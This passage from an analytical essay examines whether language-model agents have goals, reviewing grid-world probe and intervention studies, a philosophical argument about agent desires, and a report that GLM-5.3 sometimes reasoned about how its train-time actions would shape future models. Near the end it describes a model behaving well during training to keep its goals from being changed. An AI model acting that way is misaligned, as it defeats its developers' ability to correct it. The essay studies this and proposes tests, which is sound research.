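| There is no door | No | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, one with a key on it | No | 67.3% | 71.4%, against 75.5% with no key in the grid |

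The first two rows amount to one of the manipulations for sub-goals, making the suspected sub-goal useless. The fall from 100% to 17% suggests that the key was mainly a sub-goal. Some attraction remained, since 75% of the agent's wrong moves in the grid without a door were towards the key, though fewer than 3% of its moves were wrong. The last row is harder to interpret because taking the key had no drawback there, and Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the agent chose the same route when the key was absent. The success rates differ by about four runs in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

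Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which would be a disposition left by training. But the instructions could also be responsible. Even when the grid had no door, they included an explanation of how keys open doors, with emphasis on the agent having to pick up the key first. A researcher could separate the two causes by deleting the explanation, or by keeping it and giving the key a meaningless name. If the model were still attracted to the key without the explanation, training would be the more likely cause.

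### What the probes read

To look for internal representations, Arghal and colleagues recorded the network's activity just before the model started reasoning and again just before it gave its move. They trained a probe to predict the contents of each grid square from this activity. It was right for up to 75.7% of squares, compared with 39.1% for a simpler probe on the same grids. It located the target only roughly, but even on the largest grids its best guess was on average less than two steps away. The probe's accuracy across the grid fell from about 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterward.

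This is evidence that the model represents its surroundings. But the target was in view throughout, so the result provides little evidence about whether the representation would be active in the target's absence. The agent had to stand on the target square, but the probe read only where that square was.

Arghal and colleagues tried hiding the target by covering most of the grid in fog, which lifted as the agent came within three squares. The model went back and forth, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, also backtracked needlessly. The researchers dropped the experiment because they couldn't tell whether the agent lacked the goal or the ability. The experiment would be worth repeating with a model that can find its way in fog.

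Arghal and colleagues used a second set of probes to try to predict the agent's next ten moves. This test bears more directly on the first two conditions because those moves had not yet happened. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it. For longer plans, however, it was more accurate before reasoning, when it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the overall route to the next step.

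Beating random guessing, which would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, is a low standard. Routes through a grid often repeat a direction, so a probe that had only learned which sequences are common would do better than chance. And once the model has reasoned, the next move may already appear in the text, so the probe could be decoding the model's memory of that text.

The researchers also checked whether the decoded maps explained the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so they argue that many failures came from an imprecise map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the reverse was also common. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest were right on the real grid, so the model must have been using information that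 the probe missed.

For the third condition, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity recorded when the agent or the target was on a different square. Replacing it at one layer (one of the network's successive stages of processing) never changed the move in 456 attempts, but replacing it at all layers together did. However, replacing everything the network computes about the grid is close to giving it another grid. Like the edits to the maze-solving network, this intervention changed where the target seemed to be but didn't show what made the agent go there.

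### Beliefs, preferences and actions

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same model, separated what the agent believed from what it preferred. The study used one 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door, and recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. At each step the model received the current grid and was told whether it held the key, but it had no record of its earlier moves or reasoning.

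They estimated beliefs with probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together these gave a probability for each of the 142 possible states. They estimated preferences from the agent's choices, by fitting a value g for each state so that the agent would be more likely to choose moves leading to states with higher values:

probability of a move = exp(g(state after that move)) / (sum of exp(g(state after each possible move)))

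The belief–action gap compares the agent's move with the best one available, given its estimated beliefs and preferences:

gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the move taken)

In an example that Okcu and colleagues constructed, the agent is unsure which square it is on. Averaged over the squares it might be on, going up is worth 3.95 and going right is worth 2.47. If the agent goes right, the gap is 1.48.

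The researchers compared moves that the model made after reasoning with moves that they forced it to make immediately.

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe is right about the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe is right about the door | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe places the agent within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Fitted values predict the agent's move | 29.2% | 45.2% |
| Average belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |

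After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its estimated beliefs and preferences better, even though its situation could be decoded less accurately with the probes. Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from how the agent turns information into action rather than from missing information. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall although the model, when asked, correctly answered that the way was blocked. They acknowledge that asking may bring out information the model didn't use when it moved.

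The estimates of preference are the weakest part of this. Guessing at random would predict 25% of moves, so 29.2% is hardly better, though some of the inaccuracy may come from errors in the fitted values. In a separate grid with four rooms, the method predicted 96.0% of moves when the researchers fitted it to shortest routes, but only 45.4% when they fitted it to the agent's own moves. Either the agent's preferences were less consistent than a planner's or they didn't have the form the method assumes. The fitted values are also an attributed goal, because the method fits them to behaviour and uses the network's activity only to describe each state.

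The questions about walls provide good evidence about how instructions affect the model. With the same parameters and grid, the model answers a question or makes a move depending on the instructions in the text.

### Whether the reasoning text carries the goal

Okcu and colleagues then interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. At the start, the model gave an average probability of 0.35 to the move it would eventually make. Over the last quarter of the reasoning, the average was 0.92. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. Okcu and colleagues call this point "action commitment", but committing to a single move is much less than committing to a goal.

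They also edited either the reasoning text or the network's activity to see which had more effect on the move. For the text edits, they either gave the model reasoning from a different decision or added a sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was the correct one. For the internal edits, they changed the network's activity at the last twelve or so tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reasoning.

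| Edit | Effect on the move |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from another decision | The move that went with the new reasoning got a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the original move 0.13 to 0.17 |
| A sentence recommending the second choice | The model switched in 62.5% of cases when it was most confident, and in all cases when it was least confident |
| A neutral sentence | The model switched in 9.6% of cases |
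| Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a move | The model made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as for a random push |
| Replacing a small component of the activity | No intended changes |
| Replacing all the activity for those tokens at one layer | The model made the intended move in 20.8% of cases, at the best layer |

It is tempting to conclude that the agent's goal is in the text it writes. The experiment doesn't support this, for several reasons.

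First, the text edits were much larger than the internal edits, each of which changed a short stretch of activity at one layer. A model can use text only by computing internal activity from it, so an added sentence changes the activity at every layer. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activity at every layer, the move did change. Okcu and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the internal information is unused.

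The probe predicted how decided the model was with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. That measure doesn't show which move the model had decided on, so it isn't surprising that editing activity at that site often failed to produce a particular move.

More importantly, all these edits were aimed at moves, and the target square stayed the same. The text could therefore determine the route while the goal was represented elsewhere. For the same reason, the switches don't show that the agent was weakly committed to the target.

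The timing also weakens the inference. In 753 decisions, the reasoning explicitly settled on a move, but in almost all of them the model's forced choice had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier. The probability of the eventual move also rose to 0.92 in stretches of reasoning that had not yet mentioned any move as an option. The earlier text might still have contained facts that implied the move, such as the position of a wall.

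Finally, an average run lasted about 16 moves, and the program discarded the reasoning after every move. The reasoning for one move therefore could not keep the agent heading for the same square on the next. The instructions did that in this agent, because the program sent them again for every move.

A better experiment would change the target in the reasoning text without specifying a move. A researcher could add a sentence saying that the task is to reach the lower left corner, start the agent from several squares, and see whether it gets there. The agent would have to keep its reasoning from one step to the next so that the researcher could also test whether the new target lasted. The instructions would still name the old target, and it isn't clear which one the agent would follow. When Okcu and colleagues told the model to disregard reasoning taken from another decision, the instruction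 changed its move in only 5.8% of cases.

### The case that language agents have desires

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing language agents have desires according to most leading theories of desire. Their main example is a group of simulated characters in a virtual town called Smallville. Each character has a memory, written in English, of what it has observed and what it wants. A language model picks out the relevant parts and turns them into a plan for the day. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited all the other residents, asked them what they would like to do and used their suggestions.

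On dispositional theories, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the character's behaviour fits this. It also fits interpretationist theories such as Dennett's, because it would be hard to explain the character's conversations without mentioning the party. Representational theories also require an internal state with the right meaning and effects. The sentence in the character's memory means that the character wants a party, and helps to cause the party planning. Philosophers have long debated whether we think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that these agents do, in English. Other theories define desire by its role in everyday psychology, and the designers built the memory to play that role.

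They concede that other theories give a different answer. If a desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, an agent without consciousness can't have desires. Language agents also might not have desires if desires are whatever plays the relevant role in the scientific theory of human minds, since these agents work so differently from human minds internally.

The most serious reply is that the memory only describes a desire. A novelist might keep a card that says "Emma wants to give a party". The card has a clear meaning, affects what the novelist writes, and makes Emma's behaviour predictable. But the novelist doesn't want to give a party. Similarly, the language model may be producing text about a character who wants to give one.

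This reply is strong against the argument from representation, since the card also has a meaning and effects but isn't a desire. But we refuse to call the card a desire partly because the novelist has other goals that explain its effects. If the party spoiled the plot, the novelist would cut it. A researcher could test the Smallville character by making the party difficult to arrange and making some other turn of events more natural for a story. If the character keeps finding ways to hold the party, and stops when someone deletes the sentence from its memory, then the agent as a whole has the goal, whether or not the language model alone has any. If the character drops the party for whatever makes a better story, the novelist comparison is apt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example doesn't settle this, because the party they describe met no such obstacle.

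Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are interested in desires because, on a popular theory, getting what you desire makes your life go better. An agent could pass all the tests for having a goal even if achieving that goal would not make its life go better. Some philosophers who hold the theory count only desires that involve genuine attraction, which is more than a disposition to act.

### Success when the parameters are fixed

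A language model's parameters are normally fixed during use, so the fourth check is whether the model registers success. Neither grid-world study tested this. Runs ended when the agent reached the target, so the model presumably never received a grid showing the agent already there.

An agent with a memory can meet the fourth condition, that success changes what the agent does next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft using the language model GPT-4. Whenever Voyager makes a new item, it saves the working instructions to a library and can later use them as steps towards more complicated items. The change is stored in a file rather than in GPT-4 itself.

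### Persistence when training could change the goal

Further training is one obstacle a committed agent might face, since it could remove the goal itself. An agent that tried to prevent this would show a kind of persistence that the corridor tests don't cover.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports something close to this. Højmark and Newman, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, were reading transcripts from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3 and found that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and the test environments did not mention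 training.

The concern is that a model with goals its developers don't want could use the same reasoning to protect those goals. It could behave well during training so that training wouldn't change its goals, then pursue them afterwards. In the reported examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended.

This is good evidence that reasoning text can refer to a future state, even when nothing in the surroundings brings it up. It is weaker evidence of commitment, because the reasoning appeared only occasionally and a model can write down a consideration that has no effect on its choice. In Okcu and colleagues' experiment, about half of the reasoning came after the preferred move had stopped changing. A researcher could delete the passage about training and let the model continue, or convince it that nobody will train on its output.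 If the model then acted differently, the concern about future models was probably influencing its actions.

It is also unclear why the model was protecting its behaviour. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, out of reward-seeking and "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test or training environment is really checking. OpenAI found that elaborate metagaming in one of its models made it hard to tell whether that model thought it was in training. If Højmark and Newman are right, the model may have learned to write such passages because they accompanied high rewards, and concern for future models might not be a goal.

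The manipulations for sub-goals could help here. Suppose a researcher tells the model that its developers now want a different behaviour. If the model starts protecting the new behaviour, then protecting the old one was a sub-goal of doing what the developers want. If it keeps protecting the old one, the old behaviour looks more like a final goal. To test for reward-seeking, the researcher would need a case in which the model expects a high reward for something it knows the developers don't want.

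### Verdicts

The table applies the four conditions to the agents in this section. For the instructions, the agent includes the program around the model. The instructions persist because that program would keep sending "reach the target" even if walls enclosed the target. Most entries for the dispositions are unknown because the attraction to keys has been observed in behaviour, but nobody has found a representation behind it.

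| Condition | Instructions and stored notes | Reasoning text | Internal activity | Dispositions left by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to a future state | Met | Met | Met for the next move; unknown for reaching the target | Unknown |
| Active while that state is absent | Met | Met | Met for the next move; unknown for reaching the target | Unknown |
| Commits the agent and drives behaviour | Met while the program keeps supplying the text | Not met if the program discards the text after each move; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
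| Produces a learning signal when reached | Met with a memory like Voyager's; not met without one | Unknown | Unknown | Not met while the parameters are fixed |
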